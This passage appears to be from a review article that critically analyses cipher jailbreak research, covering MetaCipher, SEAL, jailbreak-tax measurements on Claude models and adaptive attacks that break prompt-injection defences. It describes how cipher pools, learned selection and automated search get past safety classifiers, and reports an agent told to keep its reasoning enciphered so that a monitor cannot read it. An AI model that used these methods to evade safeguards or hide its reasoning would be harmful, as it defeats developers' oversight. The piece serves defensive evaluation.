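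Q-learning is an odd choice here. It suits problems in which an action leads to a new situation, as a move in chess does, and the term 0.9 × max Q represents the reward expected from there. In MetaCipher the situation stays the same, so the term adds part of the best cipher's value to the value of every cipher tried. If the selector had drawn C in the example, the refusal would have raised C's value from 0.20 to 0.37.

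The printed algorithm also stops after a success without updating the table, so the +1 reward is never recorded. The researchers' program may differ, but the printed version learns only from failures, and sometimes in the wrong direction. This is a reason to question how much the learning contributes.

### What 21 ciphers achieve between them

Before testing the selector, Chen and colleagues tried all 21 ciphers on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, against 12 leading models of spring 2025, making about 131,000 queries in total. Most individual ciphers succeeded on fewer than 70% of requests. Yet for each of the eight models that were not reasoning models, at least one cipher worked on more than 93% of requests. The other four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For the most resistant of these, Google's Gemini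 2.5 Pro, at least one cipher worked on 45% of requests.

A high combined rate does not require any single cipher to work well. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, applies to different ciphers too if their successes are independent. For 21 ciphers that each work on a tenth of requests, it gives

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the ciphers succeed or fail independently of one another. If all 21 ciphers worked on the same tenth of the requests, the combined rate would be only 10%. If 70% of requests resisted every cipher and each cipher had a one-in-three chance on the rest, the average success rate per cipher would still be 10%, but the combined rate would be 30%. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the same formula in their benchmarking study, warn that it may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attacks adapt.

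In Chen and colleagues' preprint, a basic version of MetaCipher succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another standard collection, with one attempt at each. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would have raised the rate to 72%. It rose only to 27%, so many of the requests must have been hard for almost every cipher the software tried.

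The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between different ciphers' successes, and found less overlap on models harder to jailbreak. They infer that switching ciphers after a failure helps more against safer models. That doesn't follow, because overlap falls with the success rate even when ciphers are unrelated. Two independent ciphers that each succeed with probability p have an expected overlap of roughly p / (2 − p), which is 0.54 when p is 0.7 and 0.05 when p is 0.1.

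As with Huang's set of 20 transformations, some of the benefit may come simply from having more tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. One reply per request produced no successes under their stricter judge. With 100 replies per request, half the requests counted as successes, though some replies were incoherent. Chen and colleagues reduced this effect by setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting, an open model run on their own computers gives the same reply every time, but commercial models' replies still vary.

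The formula also shows what a defender gains by blocking ciphers. If 21 independent ciphers each succeed 10% of the time, as before, blocking 11 of them cuts the combined rate from 89% to 65%. Halving the success rate of all 21 instead cuts it to 66%. But the attacker can undo the blocking by adding 11 new ciphers, whereas the halving lasts if it carries over to ciphers the defender has not seen.

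### Learned choice against random choice

In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested the selector directly by running four variants of MetaCipher on the 400 requests they took from HarmBench, against two open models, Falcon3 and InternLM2.5. The random variant picks any untried cipher. The greedy variant works down a ranking from earlier tests on the same model and does not learn during the attack. The third variant starts with an empty table and learns only from the current attack, without the similarity adjustment. The full variant uses the earlier results and also learns during the attack.

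| Way of choosing | Falcon3: success | Falcon3: average queries | InternLM2.5: success | InternLM2.5: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.2% | 4.23 | 71.0% | 3.97 |
| Greedy | 79.5% | 3.84 | 72.8% | 3.63 |
| Learning from an empty table | 76.2% | 3.09 | 73.0% | 3.53 |
| Full system | 83.0% | 3.49 | 77.8% | 3.91 |

On Falcon3, the full system beat random choice by 10.8 percentage points, or about 43 requests. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but random choice still achieved 87% of the full system's success rate. On InternLM2.5, the gap was 6.8 points, and the full system saved almost no queries. Most of MetaCipher's success therefore comes from having a varied pool of ciphers and a prompt that works with many of them, rather than from choosing well among them.

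The greedy version only looks up old results, which isn't learning in the ordinary sense, yet it beats random choice by 7.3 points on Falcon3, compared with 10.8 for the full system. The 3.5-point difference is 14 requests out of 400, few enough to be luck.

The researchers' account of this test doesn't always match their results table. They write that the version with the empty table is consistently better than the greedy one, and conclude that an attacker needs no earlier data. But on HarmBench with Falcon3, the empty-table version scored lower, at 76.2% against 79.5%. It scored higher in the other three comparisons, though on HarmBench with InternLM2.5 it led by a single request. The other two comparisons used a different collection of requests called StrongREJECT. On StrongREJECT with Falcon3, both simpler versions scored slightly higher than the full system. The text also refers to four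 open models, but the results table covers two.

The figure of ten queries per request excludes the tests that filled the selector's table. Running 21 ciphers on the 520 AdvBench requests takes 10,920 queries for each target model, and Chen and colleagues found that one model's table does not transfer to another. An attacker who skips these tests can only use the version that starts with an empty table.

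The prompt around the cipher can matter more than the selector. In a separate test on JailbreakBench, the researchers removed one fixed element of the prompt unrelated to the cipher. Success within ten attempts fell from 60% to 13% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose slightly, from 68% to 72%, against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the element in place, success rose by about 25 percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth on each of the three targets. Some of that gain comes from trying different ciphers, and the rest from the selector, the changes to the keywords and ordinary variation in the replies.

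### SEAL learns to stack ciphers

A month before the MetaCipher preprint, *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, another framework that learns from failure. SEAL targets reasoning models. It enciphers the whole request and, like string compositions, applies several ciphers in a row, using up to six from a pool of eight. Without repeats, that allows 28,960 ordered sequences, although some produce identical text.

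SEAL sorts its eight ciphers into four groups and keeps a preference score for each group. A success ends the search, so the scores change only after failures. A group's score falls further if it supplied more of the failed ciphers, and SEAL is more likely to draw next from groups with higher scores. SEAL then lengthens the chain of ciphers and makes smaller score adjustments as the chain grows, because when a chain of five fails it is hard to tell which cipher caused the failure. Chen and colleagues criticise SEAL for this difficulty, and say that stacking ciphers also makes the output unstable and requires many queries. MetaCipher's pool contains only single ciphers, though it could include stacked ones.

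Together, the two papers suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how complex the cipher is. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, apart from DeepSeek's, resisted ciphers much better than other models. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. Attacks that stacked two or more ciphers succeeded more often with reasoning on, and they conclude that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to complex attacks. With one cipher, reasoning seemed to help the defence, which agrees with MetaCipher's results. A plausible explanation is that a model can already read a simple cipher, so extra reasoning mainly gives it a chance to notice the harm, whereas with a complicated cipher the model may need reasoning to decode the request.

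SEAL's preliminary test also helps check whether ciphers succeed independently of one another. The researchers tried nine ciphers individually on 1,583 harmful requests to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each cipher worked on between 15% and 27% of the requests, and at least one worked on 81.3%. If the ciphers succeeded independently, the expected figure would be about 89% (one minus the product of the nine failure rates). The gap is much smaller than the one in MetaCipher's results on Gemini. But each new cipher was also a new attempt, so the test can't separate the effect of changing ciphers from the effect of trying again.

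For the main test, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues chose 125 of the 296 requests that had resisted every cipher used alone. SEAL's learning version succeeded on 80.8% of these requests against o4-mini and 85.6% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while random stacking succeeded on 68.8% and 65.6%. SEAL's large lead over single-cipher attacks on o4-mini is less impressive because the researchers had already removed the requests on which those attacks worked.

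The gaps between learned and random choice are larger than MetaCipher's, but the two versions do not seem to have had the same number of attempts. The random score for Claude comes from chains of exactly three ciphers. The learning version gets credit for a request if a chain of any length from one to six works. Random chains of two ciphers succeeded on 53.6% of the requests and random chains of three on 65.6%. If those successes were independent, one attempt at each length would give

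1 − (1 − 0.536) × (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.84

That nearly matches the learning version. Overlap would lower the figure, but the learning version also had four other lengths to try. A fair test would give random stacking the same number of attempts at the same lengths. Without such a test, SEAL's results are weak evidence that learning helps.

### How much depends on the judge

Between the preprint and the conference version, MetaCipher's headline results fell. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues used their own judge to score the attack on JailbreakBench. For the conference they used the benchmark's judge:

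| Target | Success within ten attempts, preprint | Success within ten attempts, conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 | 98% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 60% |

The change of judge is probably the main reason, but it may not be the only one. Falcon3's first-attempt success rate rose from 47% to 62%, and a uniformly stricter judge could not explain that increase.

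A wrong verdict from the judge does more damage in MetaCipher than in a one-shot test, because its verdict also determines when the search stops. If the judge wrongly marks a useless reply as a success, the search ends before MetaCipher tries the remaining ciphers. The query counts suggest that this happened in the HarmBench test. Against Falcon3, the empty-table version failed on 23.8% of requests and averaged 3.09 queries per request. If every failed search had run to ten queries, the failures alone would account for 2.38 of those 3.09 queries, leaving less than one query for each success, which is impossible. So if the limit was ten, as in the other tests, some of the failed searches must have stopped early.

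Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three general-purpose models found only 6% to 65% of the replies that people had labelled as successes, though 81% to 94% of the replies they marked as successes were correctly marked. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the successes, but about one in six of the replies it marked as successes was a false positive.

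False successes accumulate when an attack has many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies, and its errors are independent. Over 21 attempts it would credit the attack with success on

1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 35%

of requests even if no cipher ever worked. MetaCipher's 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro is such a 21-attempt figure, scored by a language model, so it could be well above the true rate. The rates above 93% for the other models are less exposed to this problem, since an error rate of 2% could not produce them alone.

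SEAL's figures are more reliable in this respect because people reviewed every reply that the automatic judge had marked as unsafe. Their review lowered the success rate from 89.5% to 85.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 90.0% to 84.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers did not look for successes that the judge had missed.

### The claim that the attack will last

The title of the conference version calls MetaCipher "time-persistent". Chen and colleagues argue that earlier jailbreaks lost their effect as developers updated their models, and that a framework that can change ciphers will adapt. However, all their targets were models available by May 2025, and they did not test the same model before and after a safety update. Success against several models at one time shows that the attack can handle different safeguards, but it is little evidence of how well the attack would work once a developer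 had trained against it. SEAL's designers likewise meant it to survive defences that adapt, but they did not test it against a defence designed to counter it.

A suitable experiment would test the existing pool of 21 ciphers on a model, repeat the test after the developer had trained the model against them, and then count how many new ciphers were needed to restore the original success rate. Developers have since replaced the commercial models in these tests, so neither paper can show how well the attacks would work against current models or the stronger classifiers that now protect some of them.

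Like bijection learning, MetaCipher gives defenders something fixed to detect. Chen and colleagues note that only the enciphered keywords change between attempts while the structure of the prompt stays the same, which they count as an advantage because it saves queries. But the selector chooses only among ciphers, so if a classifier recognised the structure, a person would have to rewrite the prompt.

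The researchers suggest a different defence, which they did not test. A developer could train the model to always write out the decoded request before answering it. The harmful words would then appear in plain language, so an output classifier could detect them without having to decode the cipher.

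## Anthropic's study of 28 jailbreaks: what a cipher costs the attacker

The success rates for MetaCipher and SEAL count every reply that a judge considered harmful, whether or not it was correct. A model that has trouble with a cipher may answer a harmful request incorrectly, which is of little use to an attacker. This loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax. If it were large and permanent, defenders could worry less about the ciphers that get past their safeguards.

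### The first measurements

The tax is hard to measure on harmful requests. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both difficulties by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They instructed or trained the models to refuse, or reworded the questions to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with the unrestricted originals'.

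"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks, none of them a cipher, and found losses in accuracy ranging from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that got answers more often did not reliably get more accurate ones. Three Llama models of very different sizes lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the loss was no greater on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones. On this evidence, a developer could expect the loss to persist as models improve.

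In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Because the two losses differed so much, the researchers warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

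### How the study measured the loss

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a much broader test of 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before answering. The questions were harmless and multiple choice, and came from GPQA Diamond and four biology tests. For every combination, the researchers tried ten ways of wording the task and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

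They report the tax as relative degradation:

relative degradation = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's best score on the same questions with no jailbreak. On a test of biology knowledge called WMDP Bio, Haiku 4.5 had a baseline of 82.2% and averaged 55.1% across the jailbreaks, so its relative degradation was

(82.2 − 55.1) / 82.2 ≈ 33%

For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 87.8%, a loss of about 2%.

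This measure understates how much an unreadable cipher impairs a model. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that could not read them at all would still get about a quarter right by guessing. In that case, Haiku's measured loss would be 70% instead of 100%. If only the points above guessing count, Haiku lost 47% and Opus 3%. Five of the ten wordings also gave the answer options separately in plain text. These options, which a real attacker would not have, may have helped a model guess the meaning of a half-decoded question.

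### Stronger models lose less

The average loss across the five tests fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The scores that Zhu and colleagues published give these figures for the models in between:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average of 28 jailbreaks | Loss on GPQA Diamond | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 33.1% |
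| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 7.7% |

On all five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort was more accurate on average than Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. Even if a jailbreak makes a new model less accurate, an attacker can therefore still get better answers from it than an ordinary user gets from an older model.

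Most of the remaining 7.7% loss comes from a single test, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The cloning test is also small. Its scores fit a set of 33 questions, so each question is worth about three percentage points. Extra thinking increased the relative loss on this test from 17% to 25%, even though it raised the jailbroken score by about 10 points, because it raised the baseline by 21.

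These averages include the nine jailbreaks that are not ciphers, most of which reduced the newer models' performance only slightly. If those nine had not reduced Opus 4.6's performance at all at maximum thinking effort, its average loss across the 19 ciphers would have been about 11%. The stronger models lost almost no performance with simple, well-known encodings, but a few elaborate ciphers still caused large losses for every model.

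The contrast with Nikolić and colleagues' result for larger models may come from the kinds of attack in each study. Their largest accuracy losses came from attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Rewriting can distort the question before the target model sees it, and a more capable target can't recover lost information. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that decodes better can recover more of the question. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways, including how they treat refusals. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures, while Zhu and colleagues' formula counts them as wrong answers.

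The researchers in the newer study tested only Anthropic's models, but they expect the trend to hold for other developers' models.

### Decoding, reasoning and length

Part of the improvement is that newer models can read more ciphers. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, gave models harmless text in nine ciphers and had them infer each rule from three worked examples. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45.14% of the texts exactly, and several open models decoded fewer than 1%. The task is harder than most cipher jailbreaks because those explain the rule, but the results give an idea of how few ciphers most models could handle at the time. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer models can follow unfamiliar letter mappings without fine-tuning (extra training on examples), whereas older ones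 produced gibberish.

Zhu and colleagues read GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to see whether decoding explained the losses. They found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and what they call task precision, apparently the share of correct answers. Decoding success therefore accounts for about 63% of the variation in precision (0.793² ≈ 0.63). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and some of the correlation may only reflect that the stronger models are better at both decoding and science.

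A model can also decode the question correctly but reason badly about it. To measure how much reasoning each test requires, the researchers removed the jailbreaks and compared the models' accuracy when answering immediately with their best accuracy when reasoning first. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. The average loss under jailbreaks across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

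Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 generally had larger losses on tests that needed more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question before it could reason about it. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in subject and length. They propose that decoding uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning. This resembles the computational overload that Huang and colleagues proposed for bijection learning, but neither group tested its explanation directly.

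Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, even among the ciphers alone. Once the researchers controlled for length, how unusual the text looked to a model made no clear difference. Length may help explain the large loss of accuracy on the cloning test, whose long questions became much longer when enciphered. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens there, compared with about 2,200 or fewer on each of the other tests.

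### The ciphers that pass the classifier are the costly ones

The tax on jailbreaks that get through matters more than the average tax. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with its exchange classifier. The classifier nearly always blocked many jailbreaks that lowered the model's accuracy by almost nothing, while the complex ciphers that got through 52% to 92% of the time reduced the model's capability by about a third.

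Suppose that evasion and accuracy are independent and that the loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. An attacker using one of these ciphers would then get between

0.52 × 0.67 ≈ 35% and 0.92 × 0.67 ≈ 62%

of the correct answers that the same model would give with no safeguards. This is a rough estimate. With 25 prompts, 52% means 13 successes, which is compatible with a true evasion rate anywhere from about 33% to 70%.

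The estimate is probably too high, because an exchange counted as evasion whenever the classifier didn't block it. If the target refused, or misread the cipher and wrote nonsense, the exchange contained no harmful help and the classifier had less reason to block it. Models misread complex ciphers most often, so some of the apparent evasions with those ciphers may have given an attacker nothing useful.

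Even so, losing a third of the correct answers is weak protection. Experts can often recognise a wrong answer and ask again, so the loss mainly hinders people who can't. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks similarly gives a lower "capability gain" score when a user needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release. Their main reason is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that doesn't use a cipher and that evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time while reducing the model's capability by less than 5%. If stronger models learn to read the complex ciphers easily, the trade-off between evasion and accuracy will disappear unless classifiers learn to recognise those ciphers too.

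### Longer tasks may cost more

All these figures come from single questions, but a serious project would take many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of each task to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers. On single questions, the researchers reported a loss of 8% to 15% for the same model.

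By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which an outside monitor could read. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the cipher throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. So the 40% figure describes an agent that still left plenty of plain text for a monitor to read.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of ciphers. One simple cipher reduced the score by under 2%, while the largest loss, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that is not a cipher. An attacker who carefully adapted the jailbreaks to agents might see smaller losses. For now, though, long tasks seem to help defenders more than single questions do, because the model has to maintain the disguise while doing the work.

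### A stronger model can also refuse what it reads

Greater capability does not only help the attacker. Let r be the chance that the target decodes a request, and f the chance that it refuses a request it has decoded. The chance that it both understands and complies is

r × (1 − f)

In a hypothetical example, an older model decodes 30% of requests in some cipher and refuses a fifth of those, so it complies with 24% of all requests. Its successor decodes 90% and refuses four-fifths of those, so it complies with only 18%. To comply with fewer requests than the older model, the successor has to refuse more than about 73% of what it decodes.

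Zhu and colleagues' main results cannot show which effect is stronger in Claude models, because the test questions were harmless and gave a model no good reason to refuse. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested harmful requests on ten open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. She rewrote Arabic and Hindi requests in Latin letters and replaced some letters in English requests with digits. These changes disguise a request less than most ciphers do, but they raise the same question.

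Models that engaged more often with harmless Arabic requests written in Latin letters also refused more of the harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96. The weaker models rarely gave harmful help and mostly wrote about something else.

The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, refused 74% of the harmful Arabic requests written in Latin letters, more than any other model, but it also gave specific harmful content most often, in 4% of its replies. Because it understood the text better, it gave mainly refusals in place of off-topic replies, but occasionally gave the help an attacker wanted. It refused 97% of the requests in ordinary Arabic script.

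Bin Safi asked models to pick the meaning of each rewritten request from four similar options. When asked to answer the requests whose meaning they could reliably identify, the models refused only 18%. She then had five models write out each request in its normal form before answering it, much as the MetaCipher paper had suggested. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and disguise, in one case from 34% to 86%. The gains were generally larger where the model decoded more accurately, so a cipher that the model decodes badly would weaken this defence.

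Refusals alone don't show that a model has recognised harm, since some models in Zhang and colleagues' study of lookalike letters also refused harmless requests. The researchers also followed one model through successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 points with lookalike letters. The training therefore carried over to disguised text, but the gap there remained about 35 points smaller than in plain text.

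## Published defences retested by attackers who knew how they worked

A defence that stops every known cipher may still fail against an attacker who has studied it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker may do anything the threat model allows, where the threat model is the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. If the developer changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt again before the test counts.

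### What a fixed list of attacks can miss

Let s(a) be the share of harmful requests on which attack a succeeds. A test with a fixed list of attacks, L, gives the defence's worst result on that list:

fixed worst case = max s(a), for a in L

An adaptive test looks for the worst result over A, the set of all attacks that the threat model allows:

adaptive worst case = max s(a), for a in A

L is part of A, so the true adaptive figure can't be lower than the fixed one, and it can be far higher. Nobody can try every attack in A, so even a good adaptive test may miss the worst one.

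Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a filter on three well-known ciphers. A tester first runs those ciphers, then reads how the filter works and writes a new attack:

| Attack | When the tester chose it | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | Before seeing the filter | 60% | 1% |
| Base64 | Before seeing the filter | 70% | 0% |
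| Word reversal | Before seeing the filter | 50% | 2% |
| New attack, first draft | After seeing the filter | 80% | 35% |
| New attack, tenth draft | After seeing the filter | 92% | 90% |

The highest attack success rate against the filter is 2% on the fixed list and 90% when the tester can adapt. The filter stops almost all the attacks its developer anticipated, but it lowers the success rate of the final attack by only two percentage points.

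### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of each defence claimed it could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier.

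Seven of the nine defences worked by spoiling the gradients, the calculations that tell an attacker how to change each pixel. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing information, and broke six completely and one partly. One of the six resized each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack over the whole range of random resizings and reduced the accuracy to zero. The two defences that survived trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their designers had made more modest claims.

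By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen of these defences to cover a range of strategies, and got around all of them. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single method would have worked on every defence and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A designer's adaptive test is therefore weak evidence unless it includes a serious attempt to break that particular defence.

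### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations applied the same approach to language models. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Only two of the twelve tests concerned jailbreaks. The other ten were about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user.

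| Kind of defence | Defences | Results with fixed attacks | Results with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that remind the model of its real task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the rest |
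| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero in the original papers | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

In all the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the responses and revised the most promising candidates. In some tests, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In others, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence.

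The search's success depended heavily on the target model. It succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, but in 47% against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with the same defence. The standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with this attack alone would have had a perfect score. The search succeeded in 75% of undefended scenarios on the same model.

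Some defences did increase the number of queries an attack needed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search took a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. But the system with PIGuard also completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in an agent's working material, watched the agent respond and tried again. Collectively, they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and one success was enough. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

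Most human attempts failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode with no defence, and 0.4% worked with the MELON defence in place. A defence can therefore stop most attempts and still count as broken. That is right if one success does serious harm, but it leaves out the extra effort attackers need to get past the defence.

For jailbreaks, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by manipulating the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Neither result involved a cipher, but defences that learn from known attacks have the same weakness against new ciphers. Nasr and colleagues' search also tried Base64 and other encodings without specific instructions to do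 so.

### Retests in 2026

In most later tests, adaptive attacks also did better than fixed ones, but not always by as much. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the same twelve defences on two small open models. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on the other it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Even these gaps may be too large, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

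The defence designed by He and colleagues trains the model to check that each action serves the user's task. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The result is promising, but He and colleagues ran the test themselves. The designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues retested had also run their own tests.

Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement have also done well. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that decides which actions an agent may take, whatever the model has read. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers describe this as a single small test, with a weak model and one hand-written attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection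 Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker. The only one to survive was a program that checked replies before the user saw them, which leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

Neither approach transfers easily to cipher jailbreaks. A program can block an agent from sending money or search a reply for a known password. In a jailbreak, the harm usually lies in the meaning of the answer, so the program has no fixed wording to search for, and the answer may itself be in cipher.

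### Switching ciphers, searching and redesigning

Attackers who swap one cipher for another adapt only in a limited sense. MetaCipher, for example, selects only from a predefined list of ciphers.

An automated search can write prompts that no existing list includes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed disguises with automated search on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco disguised each request in six fixed ways from the h4rm3l library, including Base64 and simple ciphers, and also ran a tree search in which an attacking model rewrites its prompts in response to the target's replies. A result counted only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

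| Attack | Successes on Opus 4.8 | Successes on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, 46,956 attempts per model | 80 | 17 |
| Tree search, one run per request | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) |

Fixed disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, counting each success as a different request. These models evidently resist familiar encodings well. Franco did not test random alphabets like those in bijection learning, so the result is much weaker evidence about those. He also used h4rm3l's library without its automatic search, so he did not test the full framework.

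Redesigning an attack means finding out how the defence works and targeting its weak point. In 2020, this required experts. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues automated some of it in their test of MELON. Their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the defence. When they gave the attacking model full details of MELON, it soon produced attacks that avoided the hidden check, and the success rate rose to 95%.

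*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the better of two AI systems could break only 21% of real image-classifier defences. Models have since become much stronger attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) had up to 16 copies of a model work together on each prompt injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all attacks by three older Gemini models within 150 queries. It resisted 87% of attacks by copies of itself within the same limit, but only 66% when they could use all 320 queries.

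Defence improved over the same period, since Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted just 1% of Argon's attacks at the full budget. But Argon's near-perfect score against the older models would have been a poor guide to its results against models of its own generation.

### Who moves last

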